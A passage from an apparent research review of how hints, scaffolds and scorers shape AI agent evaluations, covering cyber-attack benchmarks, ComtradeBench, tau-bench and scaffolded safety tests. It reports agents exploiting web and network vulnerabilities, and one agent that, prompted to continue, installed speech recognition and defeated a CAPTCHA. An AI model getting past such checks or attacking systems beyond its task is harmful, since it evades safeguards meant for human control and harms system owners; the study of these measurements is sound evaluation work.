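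In some trials, the agent also received a page of notes from an imaginary previous manager. The notes list the streets with electronics shops and explain that a nearby electrician can do the wiring. They advise leaving parts with him on the first day and not rejecting ready-made stands over their price.

Sol worked in five versions of the city, which differ in details such as the shops' stock. It delivered 4, 0, 0, 1 and 0 lamps without the notes, and 10, 7, 9, 13 and 7 with them. Its mean rose from 1.0 lamps per trial (95% interval 0.0 to 2.6) to 9.2 (7.4 to 11.2).

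The five trials without notes failed in three ways. In two, Sol stopped looking for lights once the first shops had sold out. In another two, it turned down folding phone stands as too expensive and fixed the lights to water bottles, which were too low to light a page. In the fifth, it found the right parts and the right technician but ordered the wiring on the last afternoon, and its two finished lamps were two minutes from the client's door at the deadline. Because the notes help with search, method and timing, the experiment can't show which piece of advice helped most.

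Claude Opus 5.5 gained much less from the same page of notes. Over three trials in each city, its mean rose from 2.2 lamps to 4.6. Opus did better than Sol without the notes, though not by a statistically clear margin, but only half as well with them. Ahmed and Khalil had written the notes to address Sol's mistakes and revised them twice while using Sol as the agent. The two models also ran in different harnesses, so the notes may not explain the whole reversal. But an evaluator who gave every model these notes as neutral background information would have favored Sol.

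Sol also played the part of the city and graded the lamps. The simulated technicians who did the wiring were never late, which favours the plan in the notes. Ahmed and Khalil estimate that realistic delays would have reduced the lamp count in each of Sol's hinted trials by 0.04 if the delays were short and by up to 2.3 if they were long, counting only the first nine lamps in a trial. Even the larger reduction is too small to explain a gain of 8.2.

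### Guided and unguided runs in 2024

By 2024, evaluators of dangerous capabilities were comparing runs with and without hints. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) collected 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions, in which the goal is to find a secret string called a flag. Government institutes in Britain and the United States later used the benchmark to jointly test new models.

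In unguided mode, the agent receives the goal and the starting files and has up to 15 steps. In subtask-guided mode, it answers a series of questions that lead towards the flag, such as which file contains the flaw, with up to five steps for each. The last question always asks for the flag, so the success rates in both modes are for the same goal. The agent can get an earlier question wrong and still succeed, as GPT-4o did in one example after misidentifying a file in the second of five questions.

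The questions raised the average success rate only from 9.7% to 10.9%. Of eight models, four found more flags with guidance, three found fewer and one found the same number. Llama 3.1 405B improved most, from 7.5% to 15.0%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best unguided model, fell from 17.5% to 15.0%. Each model attempted each of the 40 tasks once, so a single flag changes its success rate by 2.5 percentage points, and most of these differences could be due to chance.

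The step limits also differed. An agent with five questions has 25 steps, more than in unguided mode, but only five of them are for the flag itself. If it answers an early question quickly, it can't save the remaining steps for the hard part. Guidance in Cybench therefore combines information with a fixed schedule, and the schedule may have cancelled some of the benefit of the information.

Guidance did let agents solve harder tasks. Unguided agents solved nothing that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes. With guidance, GPT-4o solved a task that had taken 52 minutes. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet had three attempts and a more flexible command line, guidance raised the human solving time of the hardest task it solved from 11 minutes to just over two hours. An evaluator interested in rare successes would care more about these harder tasks than about a one-point change in the average.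 The 2024 rates no longer indicate what leading models can do.

### Different hints for websites and networks

More recently, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested six combinations of model and coding harness on two kinds of attack in *AGENTCYBERRANGE*. The web tasks contain 110 vulnerabilities in 15 real applications. The network tasks use eight simulated company networks with 156 machines in total. In each network, the agent starts from an entry point and tries to take over as many machines as possible. The agent has 150 steps per web application and 500 per network.

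Both kinds of task have three hint levels. On the web tasks, level 0 gives only the site's address, level 1 also identifies the pages that contain vulnerabilities, and level 2 adds the type of each vulnerability. On the network tasks, level 0 gives only the entry point, level 1 adds a map of the network, and level 2 adds specific known weaknesses.

Liu and colleagues report three success rates. "Pass@1" is the rate in a single run, "Pass@3 (Avg.)" is the average rate over three runs, and "Pass@3 (Max)" is the share of targets that the agent reached in at least one of the three runs. Only "Pass@3 (Max)" matches the usual meaning of pass@3. The last column of the table is the mean of "Pass@3 (Avg.)" across the six systems.

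| Tasks and hint level | GPT-5.5 with Codex: one run | Average of three runs | At least once in three runs | All six systems: average of three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web, level 0 | 19.1% | 16.1% | 28.2% | 10.4% |
| Web, level 1 | 36.4% | 32.1% | 47.3% | 19.3% |
| Web, level 2 | 31.8% | 33.0% | 43.6% | 20.4% |
| Network, level 0 | 31.7% | 31.7% | 43.9% | 14.8% |
| Network, level 1 | 39.0% | 32.5% | 43.9% | 13.9% |
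| Network, level 2 | 46.3% | 46.3% | 68.3% | 23.0% |

On the web tasks, knowing where to look made the largest difference. GPT-5.5's pass@1 rose from 19.09% (21 vulnerabilities) at level 0 to 36.36% (40 vulnerabilities) at level 1. Also knowing the type of flaw added little. Without hints, GPT-5.5 found 35% of the vulnerabilities that were two interactions away from the starting page but only 11% of those that were six away. This supports the paper's view that agents often fail because they never reach the right page.

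On the network tasks, the list of weaknesses raised the average rate by about 9 points, while the map left it almost unchanged. Liu and colleagues suggest that an agent with only a map still has to work out which machines are vulnerable and how to combine several steps. An evaluator who tried only the "where" hint would have concluded that hints matter for websites but not for networks.

A single run can give the wrong impression of a hint's effect. On the web tasks, Qwen-3.7-Max's pass@1 fell from 26% at level 1 to 13% at level 2, where it had more information. Its averages over three runs were 21.5% and 20.0%, so most of the drop was chance. Even three runs are not many here, because each run covers all the vulnerabilities in an application, and an agent that fails to log in, for example, may miss several at once.

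Level 0 also includes structural hints. The sample prompt for the network tasks includes a suggested order of work, a warning not to spend equal effort on decoys, and the advice that reaching many machines usually scores better than gaining full control of one. The agent receives these hints at every level. The rates therefore measure the effect of adding hints to a prompt that already contains some, and an attacker's agent without them might do worse than the tested agent did at level 0.

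### From an unknown flaw to a published fix

Two other cybersecurity benchmarks vary the information they give agents more gradually. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses 40 vulnerabilities for which companies had paid rewards. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,507 vulnerabilities from 188 software projects and asks agents to write an input that triggers the vulnerability. Each level in the table adds information to the one above it.

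| Information | BountyBench | CyberGym |
|---|---|---|
| Least | The code and the running system | The code |
| Second level | The general category of the weakness | A description of the flaw, usually with its approximate location |
| Third level | The title of the original report | The exact place where the program crashes |
| Most | The full report and the check the agent has to satisfy | The developers' fix |

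The second level differs between the two benchmarks. In BountyBench, the agent learns what kind of flaw to look for but still has to find it. In CyberGym, the description removes much of the search as well. This is CyberGym's main setting, and the best agents in 2025 succeeded on roughly 20% of tasks. That rate measures how well agents reproduce a known flaw, so it is not comparable to a discovery rate from BountyBench.

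In BountyBench, agents given the least information succeeded on between 0% and 12.5% of tasks within three attempts, and agents given the most succeeded on between 32.5% and 67.5%. This difference is not purely an effect of information, because the scoring also changed. An agent without hints could succeed by finding any known flaw in the system, while an agent with the full report had to reproduce a specific one.

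The category hint gives a cleaner comparison because only the information changed. It raised the total reward value of the flaws the eight agents found from $9,700 to $18,705. Individual totals rose for six agents but fell for two, including OpenAI's Codex with the o4-mini model, which dropped from $2,400 to $1,475. Since a few valuable flaws can dominate these totals, the losses may be due to chance, or the category may have led an agent away from a flaw it would otherwise have found.

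Such hints can also be realistic. Zhang, Ji and colleagues point out that there are fewer than 1,000 categories of weakness, so someone looking for flaws could try the likely ones in turn. An attacker can also study a published fix to find the flaw in systems whose owners have not yet installed it. The level of CyberGym that gives the agent the most information simulates this situation. A success with hints is direct evidence of danger if attackers would have the same information. If only the evaluator could have known it, the success shows that the agent can do the remaining steps, but not that it could carry out the whole attack.

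### A higher mean with more or less variation

A hint can raise an agent's average score and still make its results less repeatable. If an agent passes a pass-or-fail task with probability p, the variance between runs is p(1 − p), so the hint's effect on variance depends on the agent's pass rate without the hint. A hint that raises p from 0.1 to 0.5 increases the variance from 0.09 to 0.25, while one that raises p from 0.5 to 0.9 reduces it from 0.25 to 0.09.

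The AgentCyberRange totals allow a rough check. Without hints, GPT-5.5 found 31 of the 110 web vulnerabilities in at least one of three runs and 17 in at least two, with 53 successes in total. So it found 5 in every run, 12 in two runs and 14 in only one, which makes 26 vulnerabilities with mixed results. With three runs, the usual estimate of p(1 − p) is 1/3 for a vulnerability with mixed results and 0 for any other, so the number of mixed results measures the variance.

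At level 1, GPT-5.5 found 52 vulnerabilities at least once and had 106 successes. Let a₁, a₂ and a₃ be the numbers it found once, twice and three times. Then

a₁ + a₂ + a₃ = 52

a₁ + 2a₂ + 3a₃ = 106

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives a₂ + 2a₃ = 54. Since none of the numbers can be negative, a₃ must be between 2 and 27, so between 25 and 50 vulnerabilities had mixed results. The same calculation for level 2, with 48 vulnerabilities and 109 successes, gives between 18 and 35 vulnerabilities with mixed results.

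The first hint therefore doubled the average success rate but probably increased the variation between runs, and can't have reduced that variation by much. The second hint barely changed the average but may have made the results more consistent, which an evaluator who looked only at the average would have missed.

The lamp trials allow a more direct comparison, because Opus worked three times in each city under each condition.

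| City | Lamps without the notes | Lamps with the notes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0, 2 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 0, 2, 3 | 0, 7, 7 |
| 3 | 0, 2, 8 | 8, 6, 9 |
| 4 | 8, 0, 0 | 0, 12, 12 |
| 5 | 0, 3, 5 | 0, 5, 3 |

Ahmed and Khalil report that differences between repeated trials in the same city account for 88% of the variance without the notes and 51% with them. The share fell because variation between cities grew even more than variation between repeats. The average variance between repeats rose from 9.7 to 14.6, which raised the standard deviation from 3.1 to 3.8 lamps. The lower share therefore doesn't show that the notes made Opus more predictable, although variation between repeats did fall relative to the mean, which more than doubled.

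With only three trials per city, these variances are very uncertain. Sol had one trial per city in each condition of the final round, so its results can't be used to separate chance from differences between cities.

### Late steps that an agent rarely reaches

Hints can make rare successes much easier to see. Suppose a dangerous task has three steps. An agent finds the target in 10% of runs, completes the second step in 30% of the runs that reach it, and completes the third in 20% of the runs that reach it. The agent completes the whole task in 0.6% of runs, so an evaluator has a 26% chance of seeing at least one success in 50 runs. If a hint reveals the target, the success rate rises to 6% and the evaluator's chance rises to 95%.

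The studies support the first part of this reasoning. With the most informative hints, GPT-5.5 took over 68.3% of the network targets in at least one of three runs, up from 43.9% without hints, and guided agents in Cybench solved tasks that no unguided agent had solved. However, the studies measured final success or machines taken over, and did not compare how often agents attempted each later step with and without hints. It is plausible that hints work by bringing agents to steps they would otherwise rarely attempt, but this remains an inference.

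A failure despite a strong hint is also better evidence that an ability is missing, because the agent has had fewer chances to go wrong earlier. But it isn't proof. On the web tasks, GPT-5.5 found 52 vulnerabilities at least once with the level 1 hint but only 48 with the more informative level 2 hint, so there must have been at least four that it found at level 1 but missed in all three level 2 runs.

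### Failures and detours that a hint removes

The same hint can hide failures in the step it replaces. If an agent probes systems outside the test only while searching for its target, an evaluator who gives it the target will never see this probing, no matter how many runs she does. The agent's success rate will probably also rise.

None of these studies measured how hints change the rate of harmful acts. The closest evidence comes from the network tasks, where agents repeatedly triggered honeypots (decoy services that alert defenders) and left warnings in the logs. An agent with a list of vulnerable machines would presumably touch fewer decoys, which would make attacks look stealthier in a hinted test than they would be in practice. But Liu and colleagues do not report these alarms separately for each hint level.

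The lamp trials suggest that hints can raise the average without removing the worst outcomes. Opus delivered no lamps in 7 of its 15 trials without the notes and in 6 of 15 with them. In the fourth city, it delivered 12 lamps in two of the three trials with the notes and none in the other, where it built 13 lamps from a light whose voltage it had guessed. It had planned to test a sample before buying the batch, but dropped this rule. The notes include criticism of earlier managers who had one sample made first and started the batch too late. This may have encouraged Opus to skip the test, though a single trial can't establish that.

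There is also some evidence that hints narrow an agent's search. In two of its 15 trials without the notes, Opus ordered ready-made lights online, an option the notes do not mention. It delivered eight lamps in one of these trials, the most in any of its trials without the notes. The summaries of its 15 trials with the notes include no such order. The difference could easily be due to chance, but it is what one would expect if the notes had directed Opus towards the electrician.

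On one network task, GPT-5.5 failed to take over a machine in a run where it used a ready-made tool, but succeeded in another where it wrote its own program. A hint or scaffold that prescribed the ready-made tool could have prevented that success. A hint that prescribed the better method could instead turn an occasional success into a regular one. To be sure that a hint will help, the evaluator needs to know the best method in advance, which she often won't when testing for a capability that nobody has seen before.

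Agents sometimes find flaws other than the one described to them. In CyberGym's main setting, each agent had a description of one flaw, but some of the inputs they wrote triggered others, which Wang and colleagues traced to 10 previously unknown vulnerabilities. In a separate search of 431 projects without a specified target, agents found 25 more. The two searches covered different software and involved different amounts of work, so we can't tell from these numbers whether the descriptions made unexpected discoveries less likely. To find out, evaluators would have to run the same agents on the same software with and without the descriptions, and count every flaw the agents found, not only the intended one.

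## An experiment that moved decisions from the scaffold to the model

An agent given a hint still has to act on it, but a scaffold can carry out the steps itself. In the paper where they write a score as S(m, c, j), Zhang and colleagues took a scaffold that carried out most of the steps, had the model make its decisions instead, and looked at which results changed.

### A trade database with built-in faults

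The benchmark, ComtradeBench, simulates an online database of trade statistics. The agent has three tools, which return the task's details, fetch a page of records and submit the result. It has to collect every page, remove duplicates and any summary rows, and submit the cleaned records with a log of its work. Depending on the task, the database refuses a request, returns a server error, repeats some rows or changes the order of records between requests. A number called a seed determines the records and the faults, so every test is exactly reproducible and has a known correct answer.

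The team compared three levels of scaffolding:

- L0: The scaffold goes through the pages, retries failed requests, removes duplicates and summary rows, and submits the result. The model only fills in a few blanks, such as which query to run.
- L1: The scaffold collects the pages and writes the final file. When a request fails, the model decides whether to retry it or skip the page.
- L2: The model makes every decision and also has to write out every cleaned record in its submission.

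All three scaffolds are fixed, since none changes between runs or models. The experiment therefore tests the effect of how much a fixed scaffold does, not the effect of fixing it.

The first release of the benchmark used L0, and a simple script with no language model averaged 96.8 out of 100. In *ComtradeBench*, the post that introduced the benchmark, MateFin took this as confirmation that the tasks were solvable and well calibrated. Zhang and colleagues later took it as a warning, because the agents based on Kimi and Claude both averaged 97.5, less than a point above the script. Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-5 scored below the script at L0, averaging 89.3 and 93.2, but the systems differed clearly on only one of the ten tasks, in which faults become more frequent as the agent makes progress.

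### Two scaffolds and two scorers

Separately, the original scorer did not work as described. According to MateFin, its largest component checked that all expected rows were present "with correct field values". The released program instead compared the number of submitted rows with the number the agent had reported, and it gave credit for logging a retry whether or not the retry had recovered any data. Zhang and colleagues submitted 2,345 invented records in the right format and scored 0.987, the same as the correct records. A submission with no records scored 0.648.

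The team's replacement compares the submission with the correct records. Precision, P, is the share of submitted rows that are correct and not duplicates, and recall, R, is the share of the correct records that the agent submitted. The score combines them:

F₁ = 2PR / (P + R)

An agent that submits two-thirds of the correct records and nothing else has P = 1 and R = 0.67, so it scores 0.80.

The team ran seven models on the task with duplicate rows at L0 and L2, with five seeds each, and scored every run both ways to separate the effects of the scaffold and the scorer.

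| Level and model | F₁ | Format scorer |
|---|---|---|
| L0, each of the seven models | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| L2, Claude Fable 5 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| L2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| L2, GPT-5 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| L2, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| L2, GPT-4o | 0.40 | 0.61 |
| L2, GPT-4o mini | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| L2, Llama-3.3-70B | 0.00 | 0.52 |

At L0, all seven models submitted identical data on each of the five seeds, so no scorer could have distinguished them. At L2, their F₁ scores ranged from 0 to 1. The format scorer also gave the models different scores at L2, but the differences did not match the accuracy of their data. It scored Sonnet 18 points higher than GPT-5, although both had submitted perfect data every time, and gave Llama more than half marks for submissions with no correct records.

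Zhang and colleagues conclude that an evaluator has to change both the scaffold and the scorer to see how the models differ. The data support this conclusion on this task, although the repaired test is also coarse, with four models tied at 1, two tied at 0, and only GPT-4o in between.

### Worst case and CVaR

In a larger experiment, the team ran eight models at L2 on five tasks with ten seeds each, or 50 runs per model. They report each model's mean score, its worst case (the lowest score in any run), and its conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance. CVaR here is the mean of the lowest 20% of scores, or 10 of the 50. In the table, the CVaR values for models other than GPT-5 and Haiku come from the published scores for each task and run.

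| Model | Mean F₁ | Worst case | CVaR (worst 20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.974 | 0.824 | 0.869 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.943 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| GPT-5 | 0.930 | 0.000 | 0.720 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.924 | 0.787 | 0.799 |
| GPT-4o | 0.805 | 0.000 | 0.320 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.610 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

GPT-5 and Haiku have almost the same mean, but Haiku's CVaR is 0.079 higher. The paper presents this as a difference in reliability that doesn't show in the mean. That difference looks much less certain given the individual scores. GPT-5's ten lowest scores were nine of 0.8 and one of 0, which average to a CVaR of 0.72. If the failed run had scored 0.81, like three of GPT-5's other runs on that task, its CVaR would have been 0.80, slightly above Haiku's.

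That zero came from the task with mixed faults, where GPT-5 failed completely in one run out of ten and Haiku in none. If Haiku had the same 10% chance of failing completely, it would still have a 35% chance of completing ten runs without such a failure. The temperature settings also differed. Haiku ran at temperature 0, while GPT-5 used its provider's default because it does not accept a temperature setting.

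CVaR also combines rare failures with consistently low scores on hard tasks. All ten of Haiku's lowest scores came from the task in which records change order, where it missed about a third of the records in every run. Its CVaR therefore reflects a predictable weakness that more consistent behaviour would not fix. A customer who needs nearly complete data might even prefer GPT-5, which scored at least 0.9 in 72% of its runs, compared with 60% for Haiku.

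With so few runs, neither measure is very useful for rare failures. The worst case can only stay the same or fall as an evaluator adds runs, so a minimum over 50 runs is not comparable with a minimum over 500. A very rare failure barely changes CVaR. Suppose the worst fifth of an agent's runs normally score 0.8, but one run in 100 scores 0. The true CVaR falls only from 0.80 to 0.76, and a sample of 50 runs has about a 60% chance of containing no such failure. *READY or Not* (2026), on qualifying agents for use in companies, warns that CVaR estimates are weak when few runs fall in the tail. The worst 1% of 50 runs, for example, is only half a run. The paper says evaluators should choose the tail level before they see the results and report a confidence bound as well as an estimate.

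### GPT-4o and page 0

GPT-4o's failures were frequent enough to study closely. On the task with duplicates, it scored 1 on four seeds and 0 on the other six. Zhang and colleagues repeated the task 30 times and kept full transcripts. GPT-4o solved it in 14 runs and scored 0 in the other 16.

In every run, GPT-4o first asked for page 0, which the database rejected because its page numbers start at 1. In the 14 successful runs, GPT-4o tried page 1 after three or four rejections, fetched all three pages and submitted exactly the 25 correct records. In the 16 failures, it sent the identical request four to nine times, gave up and submitted an empty result, truthfully writing in the log that it could not fetch the data.

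The task was meant to test how GPT-4o handles duplicates, but the failures had nothing to do with duplicates. Whenever the model obtained the rows, it removed the duplicates perfectly. Without the transcripts, the 47% success rate would have wrongly suggested that it handles duplicates poorly.

The failures were partly due to the database, which returned the rejection with the same "retry: true" message it uses for temporary faults. An agent that repeated the request was following that message. Under METR's guidelines on elicitation, an evaluator could treat this as a spurious failure, correct the message and run the task again. But the same misleading message appeared in all 30 runs and GPT-4o recovered in almost half of them, so there is also a real inconsistency in how it responds to an error that does not go away.

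### Prevented or hidden

This failure could not occur at L0, because the scaffold chose the page numbers. GPT-4o delivered perfect data in all five L0 runs but in only two of the five L2 runs on the same task. The L0 score is a fair measure of the whole system, including the scaffold, but a misleading measure of GPT-4o. A developer who chose the model because of that score and then wrote a simpler scaffold could have ended up with an agent that fails about half the time on this task.

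Both readings are less secure than the scores make them seem. The evidence that the L0 scaffold protects the system comes from five seeds of one task, and the scaffold was written to handle that task's kind of fault. On the original release's task with escalating faults, L0 systems' scores differed by as much as 79 points, though those scores came from the flawed format scorer. A mistake in the scaffold also affects every model, so if the rule for removing duplicates had been wrong, all seven models would have submitted the same wrong data.

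The reading about the model has a different weakness. L2's minimal scaffold can suppress an ability as well as expose a failure, so its results are not a neutral view of what a model can do. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which tested newer models, gives an example. Kimi K3 had to move a text box in an image, and in two scaffolds it wrote a command that left the image editor waiting indefinitely. One scaffold, PI, has no default time limit on commands, so the model received no response and the run ended at the 40-minute deadline. The other, openJiuwen, stopped the command after 300 seconds and reported a timeout. Kimi then worked out what it had forgotten, checked the image and passed. As Li and colleagues point out, the failure with PI is not evidence that Kimi cannot recover from this error, because it never had the chance to try.

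They also looked at what starts a repair when something goes wrong. In ten pairs of runs, the model started the repair by itself in 180 of 192 cases, and the rest followed a prompt or an action by the scaffold. Repairs therefore depended mostly on whether the scaffold passed the error back in a usable form. Kimi, a newer model, also got stuck in a loop like GPT-4o's. OpenHands, another scaffold, ends a run when the agent keeps repeating the same failing action. It ended 55 runs this way, and in 48 of them Kimi had been sending an edit command without its required content. Kimi avoided this error with openJiuwen, which has separate tools for writing and editing.

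### When the test becomes a typing exercise

At L0 and L1, the scaffold writes the final file, but at L2 the model also has to copy every record into its submission, and some models could not do this. Llama collected about 83% of the records at L1 but submitted nothing at L2, and Qwen never produced a valid submission. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that these zero scores reflect a failure to hand over data and provide little evidence about how either model makes decisions.

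No model could succeed on one task, because writing out a complete submission took more tokens than the team allowed. The task has 750 records of about 54 tokens each, so a complete submission needs roughly 40,000 tokens. The limit was 6,000, or 12,000 for reasoning models. With 6,000 tokens an agent can write out at most about 111 records, which gives a recall of 0.15 and an F₁ of 0.26 even if it makes no mistakes. The six models that attempted the task averaged between 0 and 0.127, and the team left the task out of the main results.

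A second measure could have flagged some of these cases. In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) score whether an agent solved the task separately from whether it finished normally with a gradable submission. By this measure, Qwen's invalid submissions would count as failed completions, while GPT-4o's empty but well-formed ones would count as valid completions with a score of 0. The measure would not distinguish GPT-4o, which never obtained the data, from a model that obtained the data and then submitted an empty file. To distinguish them, an evaluator also has to record what the agent had collected before it submitted.

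A better L2 would let the agent submit records in batches or send only their identifiers, which the team leaves to future work. Moving decisions to the model one at a time would also help, because retrying, paging, cleaning and submitting all move together between L0 and L2, and the totals alone cannot show which of them caused a failure.

### A preregistered test that depended on the scorer

L1 was meant to isolate the decision to retry or skip after a fault. In 120 runs with three models, no model chose to skip. Retrying carried no penalty, so the models had no reason to skip. Every model collected about 83% of the records, a limit that came from how the simulated database handled duplicates.

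The paper draws a useful condition from this. Giving a decision to the model reveals something only if models actually choose differently and the choice changes the result. In the notation of probability, the variance of the action A must be above zero, and the expected outcome Y must differ between at least two actions:

Var(A) > 0 and E[Y | A = a₁] ≠ E[Y | A = a₂]

L1 failed the first part, and running more of the same tests would not have fixed it.

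These 120 runs were part of a larger test. In June 2026, the team had preregistered a prediction and a method of analysis, recording both before collecting the data. They predicted that faults that become more frequent as the agent progresses would do more harm than faults at a constant rate with the same average. The plan called for L2 and the original format scorer, but the team first ran the test at L1 and measured the share of records collected. They found no difference for any of the three models and disclosed the departure from the plan.

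They then ran the test as planned, with 20 seeds for each condition. GPT-5 scored 0.011 lower when faults escalated (95% interval 0.002 to 0.023), while Llama and Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed no clear effect. The plan required an effect in only one leading reasoning model, so this result counted as confirming the prediction. But when the team scored the same runs against the correct records, GPT-5's difference was about 0.00004 in the other direction. The data it submitted were equally good under both conditions, and its lower score came only from the parts that grade things like logging.

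Only one of the three models showed a positive result, with a p-value of 0.034, so the confirmation would have been modest evidence even if the measure had been right. The experiment still shows unusually clearly how a careful procedure can confirm something about the scorer rather than about the models. Preregistration prevents researchers from choosing the analysis after seeing the results, but it cannot correct a measure that was wrong from the start.

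In an exploratory follow-up, the team limited the number of requests and cut the limit partway through the runs with escalating faults. Over 120 runs, the models now chose to skip 38 times, and all three collected fewer records when faults escalated. But a script that always retried lost 0.096 of its coverage, more than any of the models, so most of the loss came from having too few requests, whatever the agent decided. When the team allowed four spare requests, the loss almost disappeared. Between these extremes, Sonnet's readiness to skip made it miss records when it had requests to spare, but kept it from running out when they became scarce.

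### Changing the scaffold on τ-bench

Zhang and colleagues used τ-bench to test whether scaffolds matter on a benchmark they had not built. Its scorer checks the final state of the shop's database. They ran three models with each of the four scaffolds that come with the benchmark, once on each of the same 15 retail tasks.

| Scaffold | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
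| Tool-calling | 0.733 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Few-shot | 0.733 | 0.533 | 0.600 |
| Act | 0.667 | 0.600 | 0.667 |
| ReAct | 0.533 | 0.467 | 0.400 |

Switching from tool-calling to ReAct lowered GPT-4o's score by 0.267, or 4 of the 15 tasks. GPT-4o tied with Sonnet under Act and came last under ReAct. One of the easily missed differences between the scaffolds is that tool-calling ends the run if the model writes a badly formed tool call, while ReAct lets the run continue.

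The team then ran Sonnet with the tool-calling scaffold a second time without changing anything. Its score rose from 0.733 to 0.867, a difference of 2 tasks. Chance can therefore produce a difference half as large as the largest scaffold effect in the table. No model's best and worst scaffolds differed by a statistically significant amount, and the paper presents the results only as estimates.

The details suggest the scaffold had some effect. Two Sonnet runs with identical setups disagreed on 2 of the 15 tasks, while its runs in its highest- and lowest-scoring scaffolds disagreed on 5. ReAct was also the worst scaffold for all three models. If the four scaffolds were equally good and the models' results were independent, the same scaffold would come last for all three about one time in 16. The results are not fully independent, because every run used the same tasks and the same model as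 the simulated customer.

Li and colleagues found larger differences on 63 hard command-line tasks. Claude Opus 5 solved 36 with OpenHands and 19 with PI, while GPT-6 Astra solved 31 with OpenHands and 38 with PI. They too counted only one run per task, but chance is an unlikely explanation for Claude's drop of 17. Even if every task were a coin toss, the difference between two totals would have a standard deviation of about 5.6 tasks. The design of *MedicalHarness* (2026) would separate chance from the other causes, because it divides the variation in scores into parts for the model, the harness, their interaction and repeated runs.

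### From trade records to dangerous tasks

ComtradeBench gives the most direct evidence so far that a fixed scaffold can keep a failure from appearing in the results at all, but it covers only one harmless kind of work, extracting records, with small, artificial data sets. That work has a known correct procedure, which developers could write into the L0 scaffold. A new kind of cyberattack may have no such procedure, so a scaffold would be less able to take over every important step.

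Most of the failures were also common. At a success rate of 47%, five L2 runs have a 98% chance of showing GPT-4o's page error at least once, and Llama failed every time. The best candidates for rare failures are GPT-5, which scored zero once in ten runs of the task with mixed faults, and GPT-4o mini, which scored zero once in ten runs of a task where the database refuses a request. The experiment shows that a scaffold can hide failures, but ten seeds per task are too few to find a 1% failure reliably, so it cannot show how often a scaffold hides rare ones.

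For dangerous capabilities, Llama's results may be the more worrying ones. It scored 0 in all 50 L2 runs, which would put its average success rate with that scaffold below 5.8% under the assumptions of the clean-record formula. With the L0 scaffold, it delivered perfect data in all five runs. The scaffold did nearly all the work, so the model deserves little credit. But an attack would do the same harm whichever part of the system did the work, and an evaluator who had tested only L2 would have greatly underestimated what Llama could do with the L0 scaffold.

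Li and colleagues describe a case closer to a tail event. GPT-6 Astra was working on an online task when it reached a CAPTCHA, a check meant to block automated programs. In three scaffolds, it stopped and asked the user to complete the check. With PI and DeepSeek Harness, the run ended there and scored 0. The third, openJiuwen, automatically sends a message to continue when a round ends without a completion marker, and it did so twice. The model then installed speech-recognition software, transcribed the audio version of the check, passed it and finished the task with full marks.

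The message appeared in 9 of Astra's 120 tasks on that benchmark, and this was the only one of the nine whose outcome differed from those under both PI and DeepSeek Harness. An evaluator who used either of those scaffolds would have recorded Astra as an agent that hands such checks to a person. Because each scaffold had only one counted run, we don't know how often the message would lead Astra to defeat the check, or whether Astra would sometimes do so without it. Repeating this task many times in openJiuwen, with the message switched on and off, would answer both questions.

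## Safety and cyber tests repeated under varied settings

To cause harm, an agent must be able to do it and willing to try. A scaffold can change either one, so evaluators have to distinguish them. The automatic message after which GPT-6 Astra defeated a CAPTCHA, for example, probably changed its willingness to continue more than its skill. Tests of refusals and fraud mainly measure willingness, while hacking exercises mainly measure ability.

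### The same questions in four setups

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, put largely the same questions to six models: DeepSeek V3.2, Mistral Large 2, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Each model answered in four setups:

- Direct: a single call to the model, without a scaffold.
- ReAct: the model can use a calculator, a text search and a scratchpad.
- Multi-agent: a second call to the same model criticises the answer, and the model can revise it once.
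- Map-reduce: the model splits the question into sub-questions, separate calls answer them, and a last call combines the results.

Gringras scored 60,112 answers, about 2,500 for most pairs of model and setup. The last column of the table comes from a smaller experiment run with and without answer options.

| Benchmark | What counts as safe | Direct | Change with map-reduce (points) | Open-ended minus multiple-choice (points) |
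|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 83.5% | −19.3 | +5.7 |
| BBQ | Answering without relying on stereotypes | 90.8% | about −8 | +4.8 |
| Sycophancy | Resisting the user's stated opinion | 33.8% | +0.4 | +19.6 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | Refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones | 74.5% | +8.4 | not tested |

Over all four benchmarks, 75.9% of direct answers were safe, compared with 75.1% for ReAct, 75.0% for multi-agent and 68.6% for map-reduce. The map-reduce loss is 7.3 points (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1). Gringras built most of the test software with Opus, one of the tested models, but the loss is still 5.6 points with Opus's results excluded. The small ReAct effect is weak evidence that tool-using agents behave like bare models, because the model called a tool in only 24% of the ReAct answers with recorded steps. Without a tool call, ReAct calls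 the model just once.

The averages also leave out large changes in opposite directions. With map-reduce, the share of answers in which Opus resisted the user's opinion fell from 49.0% to 32.2%, while Llama's rose from 11.0% to 29.8%. Individual answers can also change with little effect on the total. On a control test of factual knowledge, map-reduce changed whether the answer was right for 30.9% of items, but the score fell by only 0.8 points. Some of these changes must be due to chance, because each setup answered each question only once.

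Gringras calculates that the type of scaffold explains 0.5% of the variation in outcomes and the benchmark explains 15.1%. The scaffold's share is small partly because its opposite effects on different models cancel out, so the scaffold may still matter for a particular model.

### Separating the scaffold from the answer format

All the benchmarks except XSTest and OR-Bench are multiple-choice, and the map-reduce scaffold usually dropped the answer options when it split up a question. In an ambiguous BBQ question, for example, the passage doesn't contain the answer, and the safe choice is the option that says so. The calls that work on sub-questions don't receive this option. Only the last call, which selects the answer, gets the original question. Gringras searched the inputs of 423 intermediate calls and found signs of answer options in 8, compared with about half of the original questions.

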